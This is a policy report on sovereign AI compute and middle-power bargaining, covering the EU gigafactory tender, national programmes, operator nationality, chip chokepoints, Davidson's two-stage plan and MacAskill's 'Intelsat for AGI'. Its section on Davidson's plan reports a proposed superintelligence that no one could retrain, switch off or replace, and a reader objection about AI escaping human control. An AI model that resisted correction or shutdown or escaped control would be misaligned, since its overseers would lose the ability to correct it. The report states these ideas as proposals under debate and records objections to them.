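| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money at first, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money in total, per site | €500 million | €1 billion |

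Each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The EU can contribute up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match the EU money. With an equal national share, public money would cover up to 34% of the equipment, or about a quarter of the whole site if equipment is 70 to 80% of the cost. Public bodies will spend this money on computing time once the sites are running, so private investors must pay for construction.

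Only €1 billion of the possible €5 billion in EU money is firm, and the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Eighteen of the 27 governments have pledged about €3 billion between them, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which cites Politico. These pledges easily cover the first phase but not the second. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget.

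Companies have become more cautious too. Deutsche Telekom will take part only if industry and government customers guarantee demand, and Lidl's owner, the Schwarz Group, is building its own data centre near Berlin without EU money, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that three participants in the bidding described growing scepticism about the business model. Industry experts told it their main concern was that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) had similarly concluded that only leading AI developers could fill such sites, and Europe has one, the French company Mistral. In February 2026 Mistral announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden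 without waiting for the gigafactories.

The sites would also be small by world standards. At full size, the seven together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, while Google alone had about five million at the end of 2025. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will pass 170 million by the end of 2027, probably before any gigafactory opens, and that minimum would be about a third of 1% of the total. Bidders may build more but will get no extra public money for it.

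The rules on control are much stronger than the budget. Europeans must effectively control the company that leads each consortium, and the test covers vetoes, board seats and commercial ties as well as shares. Qualified staff inside the EU must run the critical systems. Bidders must plan to have a European software system working within four years of opening. The rules encourage European chips but don't require them, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware.

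The sovereignty conditions also have a large exemption. Big customers, including American cloud companies, can run the capacity they rent in their own way, and their services may fall outside the conditions, though the operator must still screen the people who use them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are expected to account for about 65% of demand for European data centres by 2028, according to the Commission figures in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). A gigafactory could therefore have a European owner, European staff and mostly American tenants. Europe would still have more control than it does today, because a European operator could give the space to someone else when a lease ended.

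### India, France, the Gulf and South Korea

India's programme has less money than the EU's but has already produced models. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion. By June 2026 it had made more than 45,000 AI chips available through private providers, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The government paid the providers 40% of the price for about 20 start-ups. One of these start-ups, Sarvam, trained a model with 105 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and published it in February. In November the government unveiled three more models, the largest of which, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and covers more than 100 human and programming languages.

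By August, 237 projects had received a total of 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 45,000 chips busy for less than nine days, so either the model developers' allocations are counted separately or most of the chips serve other customers.

India uses a few trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a day and still imports most of them, according to Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar in Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*. The subsidies have so far paid only for training models, though S. Krishnan, the top official at the technology ministry, says the ministry is working out how to support inference (running them). He also says the mission uses AMD and Google chips as well as Nvidia's, as NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam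 AI* reports. Having several suppliers protects India if one raises its prices or runs short of chips, but not if Washington, which controls exports by all three, restricts them. Krishnan expects little trouble, because the November chip rules did not single out India and he believes the United States sees it as a trusted partner.

France relies on foreign investors for scale. The Emirati fund MGX is backing a venture there worth more than $30 billion, while the French government has pledged, as its part in the gigafactory scheme, to buy €100 million of computing for public bodies such as hospitals and research institutes, according to Agence Europe. In 2025 Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, described plans for a French site with computing power equal to 1.1 million H100 chips, nearly twice the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories. President Macron had promised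 1 GW of nuclear power for the country's largest data centre. French law will govern whatever is built, but foreign investors will have a claim on the profits and perhaps some say over the tenants.

The Gulf programmes combine local models with American partners. Saudi Arabia's Humain is developing Arabic-language models. The UAE aims to have the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, using a sovereign cloud from Microsoft and Core42, the cloud division of G42. If G42 becomes an American company, both operators of that sovereign cloud will be subject to American law.

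In South Korea, much of the pressure for a sovereign AI programme has come from the output of foreign models. An answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the government's position, and this encouraged efforts to build Korean models. Taiwan has had similar worries. Singapore's government developed SEA-LION, a family of models that outperformed those of leading companies on Indonesian languages. Control over a model's norms is probably the cheapest part of sovereignty to obtain, because a country can adapt a published model on rented machines and keep the result.

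### What hosting gives a country

A country that hosts data centres can tax them. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than the next six American regions combined, and according to Silicon Continent, the tax they pay covers all the county government's operating expenses. The county receives about ten dollars in tax for each dollar it spends on services for them, because data centres use no schools and rarely need the police.

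Few hosts will do so well, partly because governments give the money away to attract investors. India, for example, plans a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators. Some of these incentives are probably unnecessary. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a company more than losing state tax incentives, so a government that got a site running a year sooner could collect that tax and still leave the company better off.

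Hosting also lets a country inspect the site and enforce its own laws there. The EU plans to go further at the gigafactories, where a public board would have to approve changes of ownership and sensitive requests for access from outside the EU. Inspection is less useful against a dangerous model trained elsewhere, since the host sees only the finished copy.

A local data centre can keep an AI service running in some crises but not others. If a ship cuts an undersea cable, the data centre can go on serving local hospitals, provided it holds a copy of the model. If a foreign government orders a developer to withdraw its model, as the US government did in June 2026, the data centre's location doesn't help. That order would not have affected an Indian hospital running Sarvam's published model on an Indian company's machines. The model would be weaker than the best American ones, but the hospital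 could keep using it until the chips wore out. Indian ministries already run some published models to stop their data leaving the country.

The last gain is leverage over foreigners who depend on a facility, because the government could threaten to switch it off. A data centre that serves only the host's own citizens makes the country more secure but gives it no such leverage. A large site that serves other countries, such as the Abu Dhabi campus, gives its host some, although using that leverage even once would frighten away future tenants.

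### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

All these gains except tax are smaller if a foreign company runs the site. Richardson and colleagues have the best evidence on how often that happens. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centres or supercomputers. They checked every entry by hand and searched again where the tool found nothing. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion, and recorded the operator's nationality where they could find it.

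| | Share of all projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American operators | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese operators | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operators (not American or Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five but nearly half the value, because they ran the biggest ones. The researchers weighted projects by investment because few owners publish the number of chips, and they warn that this is only a rough substitute. A bigger problem is that some projects have no known operator. If American companies ran all of these, the American share of investment would be 84%, and if they ran none, it would stay at 48%. Among projects with a known operator, it was about 75%. China's share is probably too low because Chinese projects are often not reported.

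The Oxford group's later survey of cloud hubs with AI chips used a different method and gave a similar result. American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 hubs outside the United States, or about 57%. The 48% figure is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the sample, though the projects date from before the building boom of 2025 and 2026.

Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's computing the US government could claim some authority over. They took 54% as the share inside the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%, for a total of 76%. The 54% covers all kinds of large data centres, so Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, with 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, is a better starting point. If American companies run 56% of the other 18%, the total is about 82%.

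Besides demanding data and cutting off customers, Washington could require operators to keep records of large training runs and to check whether AI developers keep their promises about how they use compute. Richardson and colleagues consider authority over operators the second most powerful American tool for governing AI abroad, after export controls, and think it may become more important if other countries learn to make their own chips.

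A country that hosts an American company's servers keeps its own legal authority over them. If American prosecutors ask a cloud company for a German hospital's records stored in Frankfurt, German privacy law may forbid the transfer. The company must then break one law, persuade a court to resolve the conflict, or wait for the two governments to negotiate. The hospital could reduce the risk of disclosure by encrypting its files and keeping the keys, but the data usually has to be decrypted before a model can process it. Chips that protect data during processing would help if the hospital trusts their manufacturer.

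A country that excludes American companies may get a slower or smaller site. These companies had some role, as operator, owner, funder or supplier, in projects accounting for 93% of the value in AI, and every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs. Richardson and colleagues suggest that some governments would do better to spend the money on applications or training workers, or to negotiate terms with foreign companies. About 12% of all the projects had already met serious setbacks, most often because of local politics and regulation or a shortage of money, power, skilled people or chips.

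### Sovereignty as a product

If American companies supply most of the parts for sovereign AI programmes, they also have a reason to promote them. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that technology companies now sell sovereignty as a product and so get to define it. Nvidia, which could sell chips to governments pursuing sovereign AI, told its investors in 2024 that countries were waking up to the need to produce AI with their own infrastructure and data.

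OpenAI made a similar offer in May 2025 with OpenAI for Countries. It proposed to build data centres abroad, adapt ChatGPT to each country's language and culture, and start national startup funds with money from both OpenAI and the host country. It aimed for ten projects with American allies, in close partnership with the US government, according to Goldman in *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world*. Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, compared OpenAI's international strategy to cloud companies giving new customers free credits until they are locked in. Under an offer like this, a country gets a data centre and an adapted version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models.

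Yew and colleagues compare such deals to the oil concessions of the twentieth century. American and British companies obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, and with them some of the control host governments would normally have had. Oil, like AI today, promised modernisation and national power. Governments could call their countries oil producers while foreign companies made many of the important decisions.

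Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with oil companies is limited, because oil companies came to buy something the host already had, while AI companies bring most of the valuable technology with them. They add that AI companies may still extract something, such as data. They recommend measuring how much technology a deal transfers to the host and tracing what happens to the host's data.

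Oil states eventually nationalised their industries, and the oil stayed in the ground until they sold it. A government that took over a data centre would get machines that age within a few years, and it would need the same foreign companies to replace them. AI hosts are therefore in a weaker position than oil states were, and have more reason to settle the terms before construction begins.

The best reply to the critique is that buying from a foreign company can still leave a country with something it controls. India bought time on foreign chips and now has a 105-billion-parameter model whose published weights nobody can take back. Almost every country buys aircraft and medicines abroad without giving up its independence. A government considering a "sovereign" contract should check whether it will own the chips, whether local engineers can run them, and whether it may keep using the model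 if the seller leaves. A contract that offers none of these is in effect an ordinary cloud subscription, even if the data centre is in the country.

### Does every country need its own cluster?

Silicon Continent argues that national programmes waste money by dividing it between countries. Electricity prices vary widely across Europe, and in the 2025 figures it used, non-household electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in Finland and 25 cents in Cyprus. Skilled people and suppliers also gather where data centres already are. Europe had less than 5% of the world's AI compute, but the newsletter suggested this might have been enough to work close to the frontier if it had been concentrated in a few places.

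Silicon Continent argues that each EU government wants a data centre of its own because of incentives rather than ignorance. Alabama gains a little through federal taxes when a data centre opens in Virginia, but Portugal gains almost nothing when one opens in Finland, because the EU's budget is only about 1% of its economy. Silicon Continent compares this to the European Institute of Technology, which the EU split among several countries and which never became a world-class university.

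The tender partly addresses the problem. Several countries can share one gigafactory project and pool their contributions, provided one site has at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. Portugal and Spain are negotiating a joint bid. But Portugal has also promised its own candidate site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, about a fifth of what the computers at Colossus 2 use. And the plan still expects sites in at least seven countries.

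Defenders of separate sites can answer that most users don't need a giant one. Hospitals, ministries and small companies mainly run finished models, and spreading that work across several countries brings the machines closer to users and provides a backup if one site fails. Bertelsmann Stiftung recommends that the gigafactories serve many customers with modest needs instead of seeking one very large one. The planned sites could also train large models. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 23 days to do 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold above which the Biden administration wanted to control model weights. Frontier developers will probably use far more computation than that by the time a gigafactory opens.

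Merging the seven sites would not close the gap with the American companies either, since together they would have about an eighth of the compute Google had in 2025. Europe's bigger problem is how little compute it is building in total, and joint frontier development would need much more money as well as fewer sites.

The duplication critique is strongest for small countries that would struggle to use even one cluster fully. Singapore and Rwanda wrote the *AI Playbook for Small States* in 2024 for a forum of 108 countries, most with fewer than 10 million people. It advises them to pool their demand and their skilled workers. Together they could rent capacity in two or three countries, hire one team to run it and keep their own copies of published models, at a small fraction of the cost of 108 national data centres.

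## What can other countries bargain with?

Countries that cannot build frontier models have to get them from others, and the best models do not reach every customer at once. When Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the first users included no foreign companies or governments. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start, according to Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026).

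To get better terms, a government needs something that Washington or the AI companies want and cannot easily replace. It can offer this in exchange for access or threaten to withhold it. Offers to the United States have worked better than threats.

| Source of leverage | Who has it | Main cost of using it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands | Lost sales, American retaliation | Used against China, under American pressure |
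| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Risk to American military protection | Taiwan briefly used chips against South Africa |
| Chipmaking materials | Japan | Customers look for other suppliers | Used against South Korea from 2019 to 2023 |
| Data centres | UAE, Nordic countries and others | Tenants stay away after a threat | Offered often, never publicly used as a threat |
| Market access | European Union | Its own firms lose useful products | Used in part, through the AI Act |
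| Capital | Gulf states, Norway | Money at risk, few guarantees | The UAE pledged investment and got chips |
| Energy and minerals | Canada, Australia, Kazakhstan | Lost export income, tariffs | Ontario dropped an electricity surcharge within two days |
| Diplomatic support | Any ally | Enemies of the United States | The UAE got easier chip access after backing a war |
| Turning to China | Any country | Loss of American chips | Several governments buy from both sides |

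### Chokepoints in chipmaking

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government blocked exports of these machines, chip factories could not expand their most advanced production. Installed machines need ASML's engineers, parts and software updates to keep running, so a ban on servicing would disrupt production sooner than a ban on sales.

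In January 2026, when President Trump was pressing to acquire Greenland, two analysts at the Dutch think tank DenkWerk proposed limiting ASML's exports and U.S. access to European markets to put pressure on Washington (NL Times, *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*). An export ban aimed only at American buyers would have little effect on AI, because the factories that make chips for Nvidia and Google are mostly in Taiwan. To affect AI, the Dutch would also have to cut off TSMC, ASML's largest customer.

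The Netherlands depends on other countries too. Less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from the European region, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). A division in San Diego builds the light source for every EUV machine. The US government can also use its Foreign Direct Product Rule to control goods made abroad with American technology.

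The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports several times, always under American pressure. It blocked EUV machines bound for China in 2019 after the prime minister visited the White House, and restricted more equipment in 2023, when China provided about a third of ASML's revenue. Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the 2023 talks, according to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*.

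The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would go further. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the US could claim authority over any machine with a single American component. ASML could no longer service the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines already in China, and up to $9 billion of its sales there would be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China has adopted decrees that punish foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese rules.

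The Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It has not publicly threatened to withhold anything from the United States.

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation against China gives Europe leverage. Casteels replies that each EU country decides its own export licences, so Washington can deal with The Hague alone, and that the Dutch need American markets and parts more than the United States needs Dutch consent. But the bill suggests that Dutch consent matters to Washington. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 because the rules still allowed it, and Huawei's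 AI chips depend on such machines. The Dutch can therefore bargain more credibly over how strictly they control sales to China than over an embargo on the United States.

Taiwan could do more damage faster. If TSMC stopped making chips for American companies for a year and no other factory could replace it, the United States would miss a year of growth in compute. At the current pace of about 3.3-fold a year, that would leave it with roughly 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. It has used chip exports to put pressure on a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of Pretoria, but it suspended them two days later.

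South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The main alternative supplier, Micron, is American but could not quickly replace their output. South Korea hosts American troops who help deter North Korea, so an embargo would risk that protection as well as memory sales.

Japanese companies lead in materials such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography machines expose. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals that South Korean factories needed, although it gave national security as the reason. South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more at home. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after relations improved. Using any chokepoint has the same drawback, because customers start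 paying for alternatives once a supplier cuts them off.

### Data centres, money, minerals and diplomacy

A country can bargain with spare electricity, which AI companies badly want. Suppose Finland could get a 500 MW site running a year sooner than an American alternative. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW site $543 million, so the time saved would be worth about $2.7 billion to the developer. In return, Finland could ask for access to every new model on the day American customers get it. Despite the contract, Washington could still forbid the company to serve foreigners, as it did in June 2026, so Finland would also need a commitment from the American government or a copy of the model it could keep using.

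Money has probably helped countries get access already, though nobody outside the talks can tell how much the UAE's investment pledge counted towards its chip licences. A state fund that pays for new data centres or joins a private funding round can negotiate conditions before it hands over the money. Buying shares on the stock market gives a country less to bargain with. If Norway's state fund bought a stake in a listed AI company, the money would go to whoever sold the shares, and the company would owe Norway nothing more than it owes other shareholders.

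China has used minerals to win the clearest success against American export policy. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks, Washington put a one-year hold on a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended its new controls. No middle power has comparable leverage, because China refines most of the minerals that other countries mine, so Australia or Kazakhstan would gain more leverage from a refinery than from another mine.

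Canada had less success bargaining with electricity. In March 2025 the province of Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the power it sells to three American states. Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge within two days. The American economy relied much less on Ontario's power than Canada's economy relied on the American market.

Signing a declaration is an easy way to give diplomatic support, so it gains a country little in return. Support in a war is worth more, as the UAE's easier access to chips suggests, but it can also make the country a target.

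### Market access and regulation

A government can also require foreign developers to follow its rules in order to sell to its people. This is the main form of leverage the European Union has tried. Its AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) wherever they are based. The EU's AI Office can demand information, test models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market.

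Other countries have done much less to bind developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 19 countries and territories and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer. It lists 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Of these, 85 (22%) were in binding law, including 26 in the EU and 18 in Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions.

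Almost all the binding rules apply to the people who use AI or sell services built on it. The United Kingdom has 12 binding provisions, all in its online safety and crime laws, and none imposes a duty on the company that built the model. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to test models, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

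The EU and South Korea are the only two that use the number of calculations in training to decide which models face extra duties. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ and South Korea's is 10²⁶. The developer of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train could therefore have to do a risk assessment for the EU but face no extra duties under South Korea's rule.

Some governments have more influence than a count of their binding laws suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order, partly because it affects who wins government contracts. Banks take their supervisors' guidance seriously for a similar reason. Such guidance can make a bank check its chatbot before customers use it, but it gives the government little say over how the developer trains the next version, since the developer can give up one Japanese contract rather than change its model.

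In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that trying to regulate foreign developers is a mistake. He says developers who find a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration to threaten retaliation. He thinks the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide to avoid making separate products, worked best when technical officials could write rules with little public attention, but governments now treat AI as a matter of national power. He also objects that a country that uses its scarce leverage to make AI safer for everybody has less left for its own access and security.

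He recommends preparing for the effects of AI instead, for example by defending against AI-assisted crime and helping companies use the technology well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise urge middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Schwab and colleagues respond that most of the jurisdictions they studied already concentrate on how people use AI, and so have largely made the change he recommends.

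People disagree about whether European rules still change products elsewhere. A developer can give European customers extra paperwork and sell the same model everywhere, which would leave other countries no safer. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and keeping a separate European version would be expensive. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that nearly half the companies mentioning the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. Companies also disclose laws because they might be fined, so this is better evidence that they have noticed the act than that they have changed their models.

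Blocking a product altogether is a stronger threat, but carrying it out hurts the country that made it. Leicht warns that firms without the best AI would lose export customers and then need protection themselves. Several governments buying together could make test results or guaranteed service a condition of their contracts. This would do much less harm to their own economies.

### Turning to China

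Countries unhappy with Washington can turn to China, the other large supplier of AI. *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (Scott, 2025) reported in August 2025 that interest in partnering with China had revived in South Africa and Indonesia. In January 2026, Canada agreed with China to cut tariffs on Chinese electric cars in return for better access for Canadian farm exports. The deal was not about AI, but Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* interprets it as a sign that US allies want more room to manoeuvre.

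The same article suggests that leverage would shift "overnight" if the Netherlands relaxed its export controls on China. That is too strong for the newest machines, because ASML needs the American light source to build them and the US government could cut off the supply. Relaxing controls on older machines and their maintenance would be easier and would still help China.

China cannot fully replace the United States either. It is short of advanced chips, so it could not soon supply Europe's data centres. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht expects China to offer to build AI infrastructure for countries that started too late, and expects this to lock them into Chinese technology. A government that accepted might also lose its licences for Nvidia chips.

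Using Chinese models with downloadable weights is a cheaper hedge, because a country can run them on machines it already has. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* identifies the main uncertainty as whether open models will remain good enough for most purposes. If they do, countries can manage without the most advanced American models, and Washington loses leverage. But if the best closed models pull far ahead, a threat to switch will not worry Washington much.

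### Why a dependent country's threats are weak

A threat works only if the other side believes the country making it would carry it out. Suppose losing the newest American models would cost South Korea $20 billion over a year, and an embargo on memory chips would cost it $5 billion a month in lost sales and American retaliation. The embargo would be worth trying if Washington gave in within four months. American companies with more than four months' stock, or enough memory from Micron, could wait. Washington would know this and might ignore the threat.

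The actual trade-off is even less favourable to other countries because Washington can retaliate in other areas. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, expects disputes over AI to spread to trade and military cooperation. The value of American troops or intelligence is hard to quantify, and few governments would risk losing them for earlier access to an AI model.

Acting together would help, since Washington would find it harder to punish ten countries than one. But Washington could offer one member a large data centre and an exemption from export controls to leave the group. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom would reliably join a bloc that defied Washington, because they need US security guarantees. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are more likely to join. But CSIS's *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe's Digital Awakening* found Europe slow to respond collectively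 to Trump's demands for Greenland, even though its own territory was at stake.

Washington needs its allies' help in competing with China. An ally can slow its enforcement of chip controls, delay a permit or decline to join a new restriction. These steps hurt the ally less than an embargo would, and they give Washington less reason to retaliate with a trade war.

### A two-stage plan for middle powers

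Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the fullest proposal for using this leverage in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. It considers what happens if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence by default, and imagines the United States eventually producing 99% of the world's output. He advises democracies with some influence over AI, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, not to build their own frontier models, because he thinks catching up would be very hard.

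In the first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as possible. They would mainly seek access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson suggests hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, buying stakes in AI companies, and supporting the United States abroad. AI companies might welcome this, because foreign sites and customers would strengthen them in disputes with their own government. Middle powers should also build factories, robots and power supplies, which will remain useful however good the software becomes.

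Davidson hopes that access to AI alone will keep these countries rich. Turning AI into goods takes factories, workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the profit should go to the owners of these other resources. That is plausible while AI remains something people add to existing businesses, but less certain once machines can build and run new factories, as his own scenario implies they will.

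If the US still refused access, the middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Davidson admits few politicians would consider this today. Much later, the middle powers might ask for kill switches on American data centres, so that the US could not take their chips and then break its promise of access.

The second stage applies if the United States is about to dominate anyway. Middle powers would first ask for a pause. They would also demand that developers build superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gave the order. Davidson wants them to start now by asking to see the rules that govern AI models in the US government and arguing that military AI should obey international law.

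Davidson acknowledges that this would be hard. In the best case, the United States gives up only an option it does not want, and in return other countries cooperate with it and do not attack its data centres. In the worst case, the promise binds Washington only if nobody there can retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or use the army against it. Americans would then have permanently handed military and political power to a machine, which he says might seem insane to them. Other countries would also struggle to check the arrangement, because besides inspecting the training run they would have to know who would win a fight between the AI and the people trying to stop it. He later suggested a promise that expires after two years, which would be easier to accept but would protect the middle powers only if their hold on the chip supply still mattered afterwards.

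Readers raised several objections:

- Encouraging allies to play the two superpowers against each other could cause chaos at the most dangerous time. One reader thought the chance of the plan backfiring "way too high".
- A permanent handover to AI would have to happen early enough to reassure the middle powers, but doing it that early would be reckless.
- Superintelligence that escapes human control would be worse than American domination, so middle powers should press for a long ban on AGI instead of helping the United States build it.
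- "Middle power" covers countries as different as France, India and Iran, which might each make separate deals with Washington.
- Most middle powers are badly placed to build large data centres.

The objection about helping to build superintelligence is the most fundamental, because it challenges the purpose of the plan. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes a related point about allying with a superpower and hoping it wins, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager". The patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war, and the ally could do little to bring about any of these. Davidson's second stage tries to protect the ally afterwards, but it does nothing to make the patron more likely to build superintelligence first or keep control of it.

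The first stage, hosting data centres and negotiating access, does not depend on the second and would make sense even for a country that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology. The threat to supply China with chips is the weakest part, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, the countries best able to carry it out, would be strengthening the neighbour they fear most.

### Why leverage may shrink

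Davidson expects middle powers to lose influence as the American economy and armed forces pull ahead, so he wants them to make demands early. Leicht estimates that they have a few years left to act, according to the podcast High Variance.

Some kinds of leverage will fade faster than others. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, and each one makes a Taiwanese embargo less damaging. Offers of money will matter less if AI companies can finance their own growth from sales. New lithography machines could remain scarce for many years, because ASML relies on thousands of specialised suppliers. Other countries' electricity could become more valuable as local opposition blocks data centre sites in the United States.

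Using more AI both strengthens and weakens a country's bargaining position. Davidson points out that developers with more foreign customers lose more by cutting them off. But the customers lose more too, and a hospital system that runs on one company's model is much less free to walk away than the company is. A country can limit this dependence by keeping a second model ready and testing that its services work with it.

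A government that expects its position to weaken should trade its leverage for things that are hard to take back, such as installed chips or a copy of a model's weights. A promise of equal access to future models could be worth more, but only while the country can still make Washington keep it.

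## How could members of a coalition share control of data centres?

William MacAskill has an unusually concrete plan for making such promises hard to break. In a note that Forethought published in January 2026, he proposes that a group of democracies build AGI together under a treaty that would set how members vote, where the data centres go and how the partners could stop the United States from taking over the project. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

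The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out so that China might join later, though Taiwan could buy in as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in other international bodies. Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the Biden administration's threshold for controlling model weights.

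The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to have a big lead so that it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

Members would own the project in proportion to what they invest, and equity would carry votes:

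- the United States would have 52%;
- the other eight founders would have 15% between them;
- countries "in good standing" would share 10%;
- later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

A country would stay in good standing by not training frontier models without permission and not attacking members. In return, it would get cheap access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. All other countries would lose AI-related trade.

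### The satellite consortium

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in space flight but ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Pelton (2025), a former manager at both Comsat and Intelsat, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that the US government first considered signing separate agreements with each country, but the Europeans bargained as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. Intelsat began in August 1964 under an interim agreement, with Comsat as its manager.

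The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 of 100 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. A simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Decisions on fourteen listed subjects, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, needed at least 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's.

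Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European country. For some urgent subjects, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes after sixty days without a decision. Those three countries could supply that many, so on these subjects Europe could delay the United States but not stop it. New members could take no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share above half.

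In practice the members took most decisions unanimously, though American priorities strongly influenced them. Pelton describes an early dispute over a satellite that the US space agency NASA wanted for its crewed missions. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative, objected that it would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. The committee agreed to build NASA's satellite first.

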